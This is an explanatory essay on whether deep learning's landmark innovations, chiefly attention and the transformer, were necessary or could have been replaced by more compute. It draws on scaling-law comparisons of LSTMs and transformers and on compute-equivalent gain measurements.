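# Whether deep learning's landmark algorithmic innovations were necessary or interchangeable

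## What it means for an innovation to be necessary, and how that is measured

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, underlies present-day systems for language, images and speech. Its rise since about 2012 came with named inventions such as residual connections, several kinds of normalization, the attention mechanism and, in 2017, the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It also came with far more computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute developers used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year.

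Because the ideas and the hardware arrived together, the historical record alone does not show which of them caused deep learning's progress. Particular inventions may have been necessary, so that the extra hardware would have been wasted without them, or the field may have lacked only compute, so that any reasonable method would have worked once compute became cheap.

People often cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton to argue that compute mattered more than particular algorithms. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and vision that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that encode human knowledge of the problem. This claim is narrower than saying that any method will do. In Sutton's account, hand-built approaches plateaued while search and learning kept improving, and the payoff came once computation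 was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use". How specific that means had to be remains an open question.

Whether an innovation was necessary matters to anyone who forecasts machine intelligence from hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that many researchers had picked problems they believed were limited by a lack of knowledge, and saw no reason why progress on those problems should track processor speed. Moravec answered that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", then sketched a toy model in which a thousand researchers get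 adequate hardware in year 20, and ten researchers with supercomputers get it in year 14. He doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, so his forecast also depended on new ideas.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated the compute needed to train a human-level system and the date at which someone could afford it, assuming that algorithms improve at a steady rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, but assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year where later estimates give about 200%. Over a decade, those rates compound to a 14-fold and a 59,000-fold improvement. Cotra also allowed separately for a "breakthrough" that would take training from impossible to broadly feasible. An annual percentage can describe gradual reductions in the compute needed for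 training, but it describes such a breakthrough poorly.

### Neural networks and the inventions in question

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Training usually starts from random parameters. For each batch of examples, a program calculates the loss, which measures how badly the network did, and the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with new batches many thousands of times.

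A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3 means a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as a choice among twenty equally likely tokens. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training. For transformers, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

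The recurrent network (RNN), the older way to handle text, processes one token at a time and updates a state, a fixed-length list of numbers, at every step. Information from page one can affect the output on page ten only if the state still holds it. Each step must also wait for the previous one to finish, which leaves much of a parallel chip's capacity unused. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading RNN before transformers, adds gates, which are small learned functions that set how much of the old state to keep, how much new information to write and how much to pass on.

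Attention gets rid of the fixed-size memory. Each position in the text produces a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The network compares a position's query with the keys of the positions before it, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the corresponding values. A word can then draw directly on another word a thousand tokens back. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares attention with an RNN, which needs a number of successive operations proportional to the length of the text. Attention needs a constant number, so a chip can process all tokens at once. But attention compares every pair of tokens, so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as much computation.

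A transformer alternates attention layers with small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. Each of these layers has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input x to its output F(x) to give x + F(x). Residual connections help training by letting the gradient bypass the layers. The gradient that reaches an early layer is a product of factors, one for each layer above it, so if each of fifty layers shrank the gradient to 0.8 of its size, the bottom of the network would receive about one seventy-thousandth of it. Normalization rescales the values inside the network to a standard range, for instance to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which keeps them from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers.

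### Four claims that pass for one

Someone who calls an invention necessary may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest sense of necessity is that the invention saves compute. SwiGLU, for example, is a newer choice than GeLU for the nonlinear part of a transformer's feed-forward networks. Gundlach and colleagues found that a small transformer needs 17% more compute to reach the same loss with GeLU than with SwiGLU. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, a developer who didn't know about SwiGLU could make up that difference by waiting about six weeks.

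By the same arithmetic, a thousandfold saving equals about five years of budget growth. This assumes budgets would have grown just as fast without the invention, which is doubtful when the saving is large, since investors paid for bigger training runs partly because smaller ones had gone well.

Without an enabling condition, by contrast, extra compute cannot be used or brings no further improvement, so no amount of hardware can substitute for the invention. For example, doubling the number of layers in the fifty-layer network with the vanishing gradient would double the compute needed for each training step, but the bottom layers would learn even less than before.

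Even then, deep networks may need a certain function performed, but not by the particular invention that first performed it. Suppose that training a very deep network requires keeping gradients at a usable size, and that two unrelated techniques both do this. Keeping gradients usable is then an enabling condition, but neither technique is, because each has a functional substitute, meaning a different method that does the same job with similar compute. The compute must be similar because a method that needed fifty times as much would be replacing the invention mostly with compute.

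The last claim is the historical one, that progress would have been much delayed if nobody had made the invention when they did. No training run can settle this. The absence of an innovation with excellent substitutes could still have caused a long delay if those substitutes came out of later research that built on the original, and the absence of an indispensable one could have caused almost no delay if three groups were a few months from finding it. A large compute saving can even be evidence against a long delay. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, so by 2026 even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM so plainly that researchers could hardly have missed it for long.

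### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard measure of the saving, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as giving it a calculator. If a model trained with compute C uses the technique, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters with access to a search engine, a calculator and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks is more than 20.

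The gain applies only to the benchmarks used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training InstructGPT on human demonstrations and preferences produced a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions and no gain for many other language tasks. Comparisons of architectures mostly use the loss on unseen text, which is less erratic but still depends on the choice of text and how it is split into tokens.

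The models compared must also be alike apart from the innovation being measured. Sanderson and colleagues calculate the gain by dividing the older model's compute by that of an equally good newer one, but for published models this ratio can include the effects of many other changes. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train and DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million, a ratio of about 11, but the two models used different chips and differed in many parts of their design. For mixture-of-experts, which runs only a few of a model's sub-networks on each token, Sanderson and colleagues therefore prefer a gain of about 7, from an experiment that held the operations per token equal.

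Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function of scale, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 5, the new method needs a fifth of the compute. A gain is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same for small and large training runs, and scale-dependent if it changes. Sanderson and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent" advances.

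Which kind a gain is depends on the two methods' scaling curves. Over wide ranges, loss falls with compute roughly as a power law:

L = E + aC^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The coefficient a sets how high the curve starts, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast the remaining loss falls. On logarithmic axes, L − E is a straight line with slope −α.

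Now take an old method with exponent 0.06 and a new one with exponent 0.09, the same E, and equal loss at some budget C₀. Measured from that point, the old method's reducible loss at compute C shrinks by the factor (C/C₀)^(−0.06). The new method, with compute C′, shrinks it by (C′/C₀)^(−0.09). Setting the two equal gives C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^(2/3), and the gain is

f(C) = C/C′ = (C/C₀)^(1/3)

| Compute of the old method | Compute the new method needs | Gain f(C) |
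|---|---|---|
| C₀/1,000 | C₀/100 | 0.1 |
| C₀ | C₀ | 1 |
| 1,000 C₀ | 100 C₀ | 10 |
| 1,000,000 C₀ | 10,000 C₀ | 100 |

The exponents are not fanciful: Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers.

If the exponents are equal, the gain is (a_old/a_new)^(1/α) at every budget. Because α is small, even a modest reduction in loss can produce a large gain. For example, if α is 0.09, a method that cuts the reducible loss by 10% at every budget has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.2.

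The research group Epoch AI describes the two cases as a parallel shift of the scaling curve and a change in its slope. Forecasters need to know which has occurred. After a parallel shift, the gain is fixed, and any further improvement in efficiency must come from another idea. After a change of slope, the measured gain over the old method keeps growing as long as compute does, even if nobody invents anything else. A chart of "algorithmic progress" would show steady improvement from either a series of parallel shifts or a single change of slope with growing compute, but in the second case the improvement would stop when compute stopped growing.

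Below C₀, as the top row of the table shows, the better method looks worse, so a laboratory that could only do small runs would have reason to discard it. Sanderson and colleagues found something similar when they trained small language models at two sizes. The techniques they had classed as compute-dependent hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

Extrapolated gains are also sensitive to the exponent. Had the new exponent in the example been 0.08, the gain at a million C₀ would be about 32 instead of 100. A quoted gain also depends on which method's compute is taken as the starting point. Davidson and colleagues start from the improved model's compute, while Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's. In the example, the gain "at 1,000 C₀" is 10 if the old method uses that amount and about 32 if the new one does.

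Most measurements of single components come from ablations, experiments that remove or revert one part and record the loss. Ablations can exaggerate a part's importance because engineers have fitted the rest of the model around it. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts of a modern transformer to older versions, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but the model with all four reverted was only 1.33 times less efficient. They compare reverting a single part to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T.

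Counting operations also leaves out differences in training stability, speed and energy use. Gundlach and colleagues note that some normalization methods and learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more stable, and that FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out attention on a chip, saves time and energy without changing the operation count. Similarly, the RNN's step-by-step processing makes it much slower without adding to the FLOP total.

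If the old method stops improving altogether, f(C) is undefined beyond that point, because no amount of compute would bring the old method level with the new one. In this framework, that makes the innovation an enabling condition. In practice, a true plateau is hard to tell from a very shallow slope. Halving the reducible loss takes about 2,200 times the compute with an exponent of 0.09 and about 100,000 times with 0.06. With 0.01 it takes about 10^30 times, which is finite but more compute than anyone will ever have.

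## Why LSTM language models gained little from long context

The design of an LSTM doesn't limit how far back in a text it can draw, but *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) reports that in practice LSTMs have difficulty passing information over more than a few hundred tokens. The reason for this difficulty matters to whether attention was necessary. If bigger LSTMs with longer training would have made use of more text, attention mainly saved compute. If they would have stayed at a few hundred tokens at any size, models needed attention, or something like it, to use long texts.

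### How an LSTM carries information forward

At each step t, an LSTM combines the current token, written as a list of numbers xₜ, with its own previous output hₜ₋₁ and its cell state cₜ₋₁, the list of numbers that serves as its longer-term memory. It starts by computing a forget gate:

fₜ = σ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

W, U and b are learned parameters, and the function σ squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. An input gate iₜ and an output gate oₜ have the same form, with parameters of their own. So does a list of candidate values gₜ, except that its numbers range from −1 to 1. The network then updates its memory and produces an output:

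cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

Each multiplication here is between corresponding numbers in the two lists. A number in memory stays the same where the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, and is erased where the forget gate is 0. The LSTM's state consists of the lists c and h, whose size stays the same no matter how many tokens the model has read.

A transformer's memory grows with the text. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes it as a memory bank that retains past information, and notes that such a bank becomes infeasible for extremely long sequences, where designers commonly return to a fixed-length memory. At ordinary lengths, a transformer's memory is far larger than an LSTM's. The first GPT model, from 2018, had twelve layers that each stored a 768-number key and a 768-number value for every token. That makes 18,432 numbers per token and about 9.4 million for a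 full input of 512 tokens. The LSTM that its developers trained for comparison had 2,048 units, so its cell state and output together held 4,096 numbers.

How long a signal lasts in the cell state depends on the product of the forget gates along the way. With a gate of 0.99 at every step, 37% of the signal remains after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. With 0.9, almost nothing remains after 100 steps, while with 0.999, about 61% remains after 500. The drawback of a gate that close to 1 is that old content stays in place while new content is added to it.

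The same product shrinks the gradient as it passes back through the cell state, which makes long memory hard to learn. To learn to keep a gate near 1, the network needs a gradient from hundreds of tokens later, but very little of it arrives unless the gate is already near 1. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) doubted in *Transformer-XL* that the LSTM's gates fully solve this problem, even combined with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient. They suggested that attention might make training easier because it connects distant words directly. A gradient from token 500 can reach token 1 through a single attention layer, without passing through 499 forget gates.

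An LSTM has to train one step at a time because of the term Uhₜ₋₁. A chip can calculate Wxₜ for all the tokens of a text at once, but Uhₜ₋₁ depends on the previous step's output, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 consecutive steps forward and another 1,024 backward. Developers can keep the chip busier by processing many texts in parallel, and they usually cut the gradient off after a fixed number of tokens. Even so, the sequential computation limited how large an LSTM anyone could train in a reasonable time.

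### Measurements of the context LSTMs used

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018) trained one strong three-layer LSTM on Penn Treebank (0.9 million tokens of Wall Street Journal articles) and another on WikiText-2 (2.1 million tokens of Wikipedia). It then altered the preceding text at test time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

"Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away" tested how much context LSTM language models use by withholding all but the most recent tokens. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-context value with 150 tokens on Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2, which the paper summarises as an effective context of about 200 tokens. Changing the dropout rate or model size, or backpropagating through a different number of steps, changed the perplexity, but the benefit of extra context tailed off in the same way. The 200-token figure is an average, and the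 useful context varied widely between words. The model relied only on the last 10 tokens to predict a determiner such as "the", while predictions of infrequent words still improved with text more than 200 tokens back.

Even within those 200 tokens, the LSTM retained little detail. Shuffling the words inside a 20-token window raised the loss much more when the window covered the most recent 20 tokens than when it lay further back. Khandelwal and colleagues could shuffle or reverse all the text more than 50 tokens back without affecting the loss. Replacing that distant text with a random passage did raise the loss, so the model retained some record of which words had occurred, though not of their order.

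A model could in principle copy a word that had already appeared in the text. When the earlier appearance was within the last 50 tokens, deleting it raised perplexity by almost 9%. When the word had appeared only further back, deleting it raised perplexity by just 2%, whereas deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%. If a story had named a doctor 200 tokens ago, the predictions of an LSTM of this kind would still reflect the hospital setting, but the name itself would improve them little.

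These tests probably overstate the value of context, because the models were never trained on truncated or shuffled text. Cutting the LSTM's context to 13 tokens at test time raised its perplexity by 25%. Khandelwal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an LSTM trained with only 13 tokens of context came within about 8% of a full-context one.

A harder objection is that newspaper articles may contain little useful information 300 tokens back, in which case no architecture would have gained much. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) provides the comparison needed to answer this. It reports the loss at each token position for LSTMs and transformers trained on the same collection of web pages, about 23 billion tokens, with the same 1,024-token context.

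The LSTMs matched transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the beginning of the context, but did worse on later ones. Their loss levelled off after fewer than 100 tokens. The transformers' loss kept falling through the whole context, roughly as a power law in position and more steeply for larger models, so the distant text did contain usable information. On very short texts, an LSTM can therefore substitute for a transformer, at least when the two are compared by number of operations, since both use each parameter about once per token. The size of the gap between them depends on the length of the texts in the test.

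### Differences that long context does not explain

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues compared transformers and LSTMs on practical tasks in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced the first GPT model. They trained a transformer to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on labelled examples of each task. When they replaced the transformer with an LSTM, the average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 69.1. The LSTM did better only at recognising paraphrases in one news dataset.

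The ablation is weak evidence that the transformer handles longer-range structure, though Radford and colleagues took their results as support for this. The largest drop, from 45.4 to 30.3, came on a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and a sentence is well within the range of context an LSTM can use. The LSTM also had one layer, compared with the transformer's twelve. If its word vectors had 768 numbers, like the transformer's, it had about 23 million parameters outside the vocabulary, compared with about 85 million. Some of the 5.6-point difference must reflect depth and size. The architecture also mattered less than the training on books, since a transformer without that training averaged 59.9, more than nine points below the LSTM that had it.

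The benchmark results that Dai and colleagues collected are mixed on whether transformers beat LSTMs at short-range prediction. One Billion Word is a dataset of shuffled sentences, so text before the current sentence doesn't help a model. Their transformer still reached a perplexity of 21.8 with 0.8 billion parameters, while the best of the models they list as LSTMs had 30.0 with 1.04 billion. But that LSTM result dated from 2016, and the transformer was trained with three more years of accumulated know-how. On Penn Treebank, where several groups had tuned LSTMs very carefully, the transformer scored 54.5 and the LSTM 55.3, both with 24 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the two architectures performed equally on early tokens deserves more weight than either result, because they trained both themselves on the same data.

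### Transformers that remembered less than LSTMs

In 2019 it was not obvious that transformers handled long texts better than LSTMs. Transformer language models were usually trained on text split into segments, with each segment processed alone, so they could not learn dependencies longer than a segment. Predicting each token with the longest available context required shifting the segment by one token and recalculating everything. An LSTM avoided both problems by carrying its state forward.

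Dai and colleagues' Transformer-XL stores the hidden states from the previous segment and lets the model attend to them. It also encodes the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions, which would be ambiguous across segments. With a context of 3,800 tokens, the older procedure took 1,874 times as long per token as Transformer-XL.

"Transformer-XL: Attentive Language Models Beyond a Fixed-Length Context" defined relative effective context length to compare how far back different models could usefully look. This is the longest context at which adding more text still improves predictions by more than a set threshold, with the improvement measured against the best short-context model in the same group. The paper reported it for all tokens and for the hardest 10%.

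| Model | Hardest 10% of tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *First group* | | |
| Transformer-XL, 151M parameters | 900 | 700 |
| QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM | 500 | 300 |
| LSTM | 400 | 200 |
| *Second group* | | |
| Transformer-XL, 128M parameters | 700 | 500 |
| The same without stored segments | 300 | 300 |
| Ordinary transformer | 128 | 128 |

By this measure the LSTM used more context than the ordinary transformer. But the two belong to different groups with different baselines, so the ratio of 400 to 128 means little. The 128 also reflects the segment length Dai and colleagues trained with, so it is almost no evidence of what attention can do. The result does show that attention alone was not enough to give language models a long memory. The distant tokens also had to be available, and Dai and colleagues made them available by borrowing recurrence.

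The LSTM's 200 tokens, averaged over all words, agree with what Khandelwal and colleagues had found by another method, even though Dai and colleagues used WikiText-103, which has 103 million training tokens, about fifty times as many as WikiText-2.

### How far compute could have replaced attention

A fixed-size state does limit how much information a model can store, however it is trained. Writing down 100,000 tokens from a 10,000-word vocabulary takes about 1.3 million bits. The cell state of Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM had at most 3,450 numbers, or about 110,000 bits at 32 bits each, so a model like that must discard most of a long document.

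At 200 tokens, though, the same arithmetic gives only about 2,700 bits, or roughly one bit for each number in the state. The LSTM had room for a complete, ordered list of those tokens but still lost their order after 50 tokens. A larger state did not lengthen its effective context either, so lack of space can't fully explain why that context was only a few hundred tokens.

At that range, the LSTM lacked a good way to find a particular item. Each new token changes the same set of numbers, and the output gate reads from all of them together. The LSTM has no equivalent of an attention query, which can pick out one earlier word. An add-on called the neural cache supplied a crude form of attention, without learned queries or keys. It stores the LSTM's past outputs along with the word that followed each one, compares them with the current output, and raises the probability of words that followed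 similar outputs.

When Khandelwal and colleagues removed the cache, perplexity on words that could be copied only from distant text rose by 28% on Penn Treebank and 53% on WikiText-2. The cache made words that had not appeared before harder to predict, but it improved predictions overall. On WikiText-103, Dai and colleagues list a perplexity of 48.7 for one group's LSTM and 40.8 for the same group's cache model. The LSTM evidently computed useful representations of each passage but did not keep them in a form it could use later. Storing them separately took little extra computation and did not require a transformer.

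Giving an LSTM the same memory by enlarging it would have required a very large number of parameters and a great deal of compute. A layer with d units and an input of the same width has about 8d² parameters, so doubling the memory quadruples both the parameters and the compute per token. A single layer with 9.4 million units, one for every number the first GPT model stored, would need about 700 trillion parameters. An LSTM could use far fewer units, since much of what a transformer stores is redundant, but its parameters and compute per token would still grow with the square of its memory. Later recurrent designs avoid this by enlarging the state without enlarging the rest of the network in proportion.

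The effect of the shrinking gradient is harder to isolate. Khandelwal and colleagues cut gradients off after about 70 tokens, yet their LSTM used 200 tokens of context, so a model can benefit from text further back than its gradients reached in training. Transformer-XL does this to a greater degree, gaining from several hundred tokens even though its gradients stop at the edge of the current segment, which was 128 tokens long in one set of experiments. Dai and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training recurrent networks, except that Transformer-XL carries forward a whole sequence of past states, while a recurrent network carries only the last one. That comparison suggests that what a model stores matters more than how far its gradients reach.

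The two problems are connected, however. An LSTM has to select what to keep as it processes the text, and a weak gradient does little to train it to keep a name that will matter 300 tokens later. A transformer keeps every token within its window, so it doesn't have to select the name until it is needed. Backpropagating through longer stretches of text would have given an LSTM more chance to learn what to keep, but each extra token adds another consecutive step to training, and the gradient still shrinks along the way.

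Kaplan and colleagues found that even transformers learn short-range patterns first and longer-range ones only later in training, and that larger models gain more from each additional stretch of context. This is the best reason to expect that compute alone would improve LSTMs' use of long context. The LSTMs of 2018 were small and trained on little data, which may explain some of their short memory.

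More training data did not lengthen the LSTM's effective context. It was around 200 tokens with both 2 million and 103 million training tokens, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, with 23 billion, the LSTMs stopped improving before token 100. The three measurement methods differ too much for the lower last figure to be meaningful, but if data had been the main constraint, a ten-thousandfold increase should have visibly lengthened the context. The effect of model size is less settled, because none of the LSTMs measured was close to the size of later language models. Even if an LSTM's memory never lengthened, more compute would still have improved its predictions from nearby text, so its overall loss could keep falling, though with a smaller scaling exponent than the transformer's.

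## How the gap between LSTMs and transformers grows with compute

If LSTMs and transformers have the same scaling exponent, growing compute budgets would eventually have made up for the transformer's absence, but if the transformer's exponent is larger, LSTMs would never have caught up, even with cheaper hardware.

Published measurements conflict on whether the gap grows with compute. Two studies of how loss falls with training data found that architecture changes only the constant factor. Three others measured loss against compute or training time and found that the exponent differs between architectures, though in one of them the recurrent network had the steeper curve.

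### Loss against training data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained language models on between 0.1% and 40% of the One Billion Word dataset and searched for the best model size at each amount of data. They compared two-layer and four-layer LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, whose internal structure is quite different. In every case the loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent within 1% of −0.0656. The four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than the two-layer ones but had the same exponent. In speech recognition, a network with an attention-based decoder and one without attention both had an exponent of −0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift the curve down without making it steeper.

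They didn't test a transformer, though, and both speech networks relied on LSTM layers. An LSTM's short memory also doesn't hurt its performance on One Billion Word, because the dataset's sentences are shuffled.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, did include transformers. They trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million English–German sentence pairs. One model was a transformer throughout, with an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the German one. A hybrid kept the transformer encoder but used an LSTM as the decoder. They fitted the loss with

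L = a(1/D + K)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions and K reflects the limited size of the model. The same exponent, p = 0.285, fitted both models, with a = 1.969 for the transformer and 2.011 for the hybrid. As long as data is the main limit, the hybrid can therefore match the transformer with (2.011/1.969)^(1/0.285) times as much data, or about 8% more.

This is an undemanding test of the LSTM, because half of the hybrid is still a transformer and the sentence pairs averaged about 54 tokens, well within the range of context an LSTM can use. Bansal and colleagues write that they don't know whether the result holds for very different architectures.

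The fitted values of K also differ, at 0.057 for the transformer and 0.078 for the hybrid. With unlimited data, the formula gives a final loss of 0.87 for the transformer and 0.97 for the hybrid. Only a larger model, which would require more compute, could close that difference.

Equal data exponents do not imply equal compute exponents, because compute depends on the number of parameters as well as the amount of data. In Hestness and colleagues' results, the best model size grew as D^0.69 for a two-layer LSTM and D^0.78 for a four-layer LSTM, where D is the amount of training data. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so it grew as D^1.69 and D^1.78. Dividing the shared data exponent, 0.0656, by 1.69 and 1.78 gives compute exponents of about 0.039 and 0.037. An architecture that makes poor use of extra parameters can therefore look as good as any other on a chart of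 loss against data, as long as the model is always large enough.

### Loss against compute in speech

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) measured how loss scaled with compute for LSTMs and transformers. The models were trained to predict upcoming sound in recordings drawn from 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries. Both architectures had the same irreducible loss, 0.306, but the scaling exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Halving the reducible loss therefore took 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to become more efficient as models grew.

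Their LSTMs had layer normalization and, above the first layer, residual connections, so the absence of those two inventions can't explain the shallower slope. The size of the difference is less certain, because Droppo and Elibol give no error range for the exponents, and fitted exponents can be noisy. When Bansal and colleagues simulated random variation of 2% in the loss of their translation models, the fitted exponent varied with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with a difference of 0.03 between the two speech exponents.

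### A faster LSTM and a projected crossing

*The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley et al., 2023) compared models by hours on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card instead of by operations. An LSTM processed 1,464 tokens per second, while a GPT-style transformer with a similar number of parameters and operations per token processed 55,416. The FLOP-based gains in the rest of this section do not include this 38-fold difference in speed.

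To make recurrence faster, Stanić and colleagues removed the term Uhₜ₋₁ from the LSTM's gates, so that each gate depends only on the current token. Only the cell state is still updated step by step, and a chip can carry out these updates for a block of 16 tokens at once. The resulting quasi-LSTM processed 11,143 tokens per second. It replaced attention in an otherwise ordinary transformer, which kept its feed-forward networks, residual connections and normalization.

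On a collection of 158,577 books, the GPT model outperformed the quasi-LSTM at every training time tested from 6 to 96 hours. At 96 hours, its perplexity per byte of text was 2.032, compared with 2.215 for the quasi-LSTM. But the quasi-LSTM improved faster with each doubling of training time, and Stanić and colleagues projected that it would overtake GPT at about 50,000 hours.

That is more than 500 times their longest run, and the projection depends heavily on the type of curve fitted. The published slopes are for straight lines of perplexity against the logarithm of time, which would eventually fall below 1, the lowest possible perplexity. Fitting power laws to the same ten results moves the crossing to about 560,000 hours.

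In Stanić and colleagues' results, the quasi-LSTM reached a perplexity of 2.215 with 2.4×10^18 operations, while GPT reached 2.197 with 1.5×10^18. This contradicts their statement that the quasi-LSTM beats GPT after roughly 2×10^18 operations. Still, at that point the quasi-LSTM needed only about twice as many operations as GPT for the same perplexity.

### The same web text for both architectures

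Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct comparison on text. They trained three designs on C4, a large collection of web pages. The first is a "modern" transformer with the refinements that became standard after 2017. The second is a "retro" transformer that reverts four of those refinements: the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule. The third is a one-layer LSTM based on a strong recipe from just before the transformer.

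The transformers had between about 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, in passages of 128 tokens. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths, then fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They also turned off dropout, which the old LSTM recipe included to reduce overfitting. With this much data, removing it improved a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

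They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law, aC^(−α), to the best results at each level of compute.

| Design | Coefficient a | Scaling exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so almost all of the change in slope came with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

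The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200) and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 (a perplexity of about 81). The second figure probably extrapolates a short way beyond the LSTM runs. The fitted LSTM curve reaches 4.4 at about 8×10^17 FLOP, but the largest run used only about 10^17, estimated as six times parameters times tokens.

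Gundlach and colleagues also changed single components of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older or alternative choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
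| SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these reaches 2, and the gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains of the four reverted components by the gain from replacing the LSTM with the retro transformer gives 21.7, but the measured gain for the whole step from LSTM to modern transformer is 7.9.

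The apparent overlap between refinements depends on how the gains are measured. From the retro to the modern transformer, fitted curves give a gain of 1.33x, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7x. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the gain is 7.9x with fitted curves and 5.9x with individual runs. Multiplying the gains from the four components predicts 3.55x for the retro-to-modern step, which is much closer to the 2.7x from individual runs, so the evidence that refinements interfere with one another is weaker than it appears from the fitted curves.

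### From small runs to the budgets of 2023

The exponents in the table imply that every tenfold increase in the retro transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.1. Extending the curves, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77-fold at the compute typical of notable models in 2017, and 352-fold in 2023. The curves reproduce the 2017 figure if the transformer is trained with about 2×10^18 FLOP. They give a gain of roughly 1,300-fold for 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, rather than the estimated 352-fold.

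The 352 is lower because Gundlach and colleagues allow for a mistake in how developers were dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. The Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that data should grow about as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues take the Chinchilla formula as correct:

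L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They calculate the loss from following Kaplan's rule, then the compute a Chinchilla-style run would need to match it.

With 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's older rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, while the formula's optimum is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. Developers who followed Kaplan's rule were training models far too large for their data.

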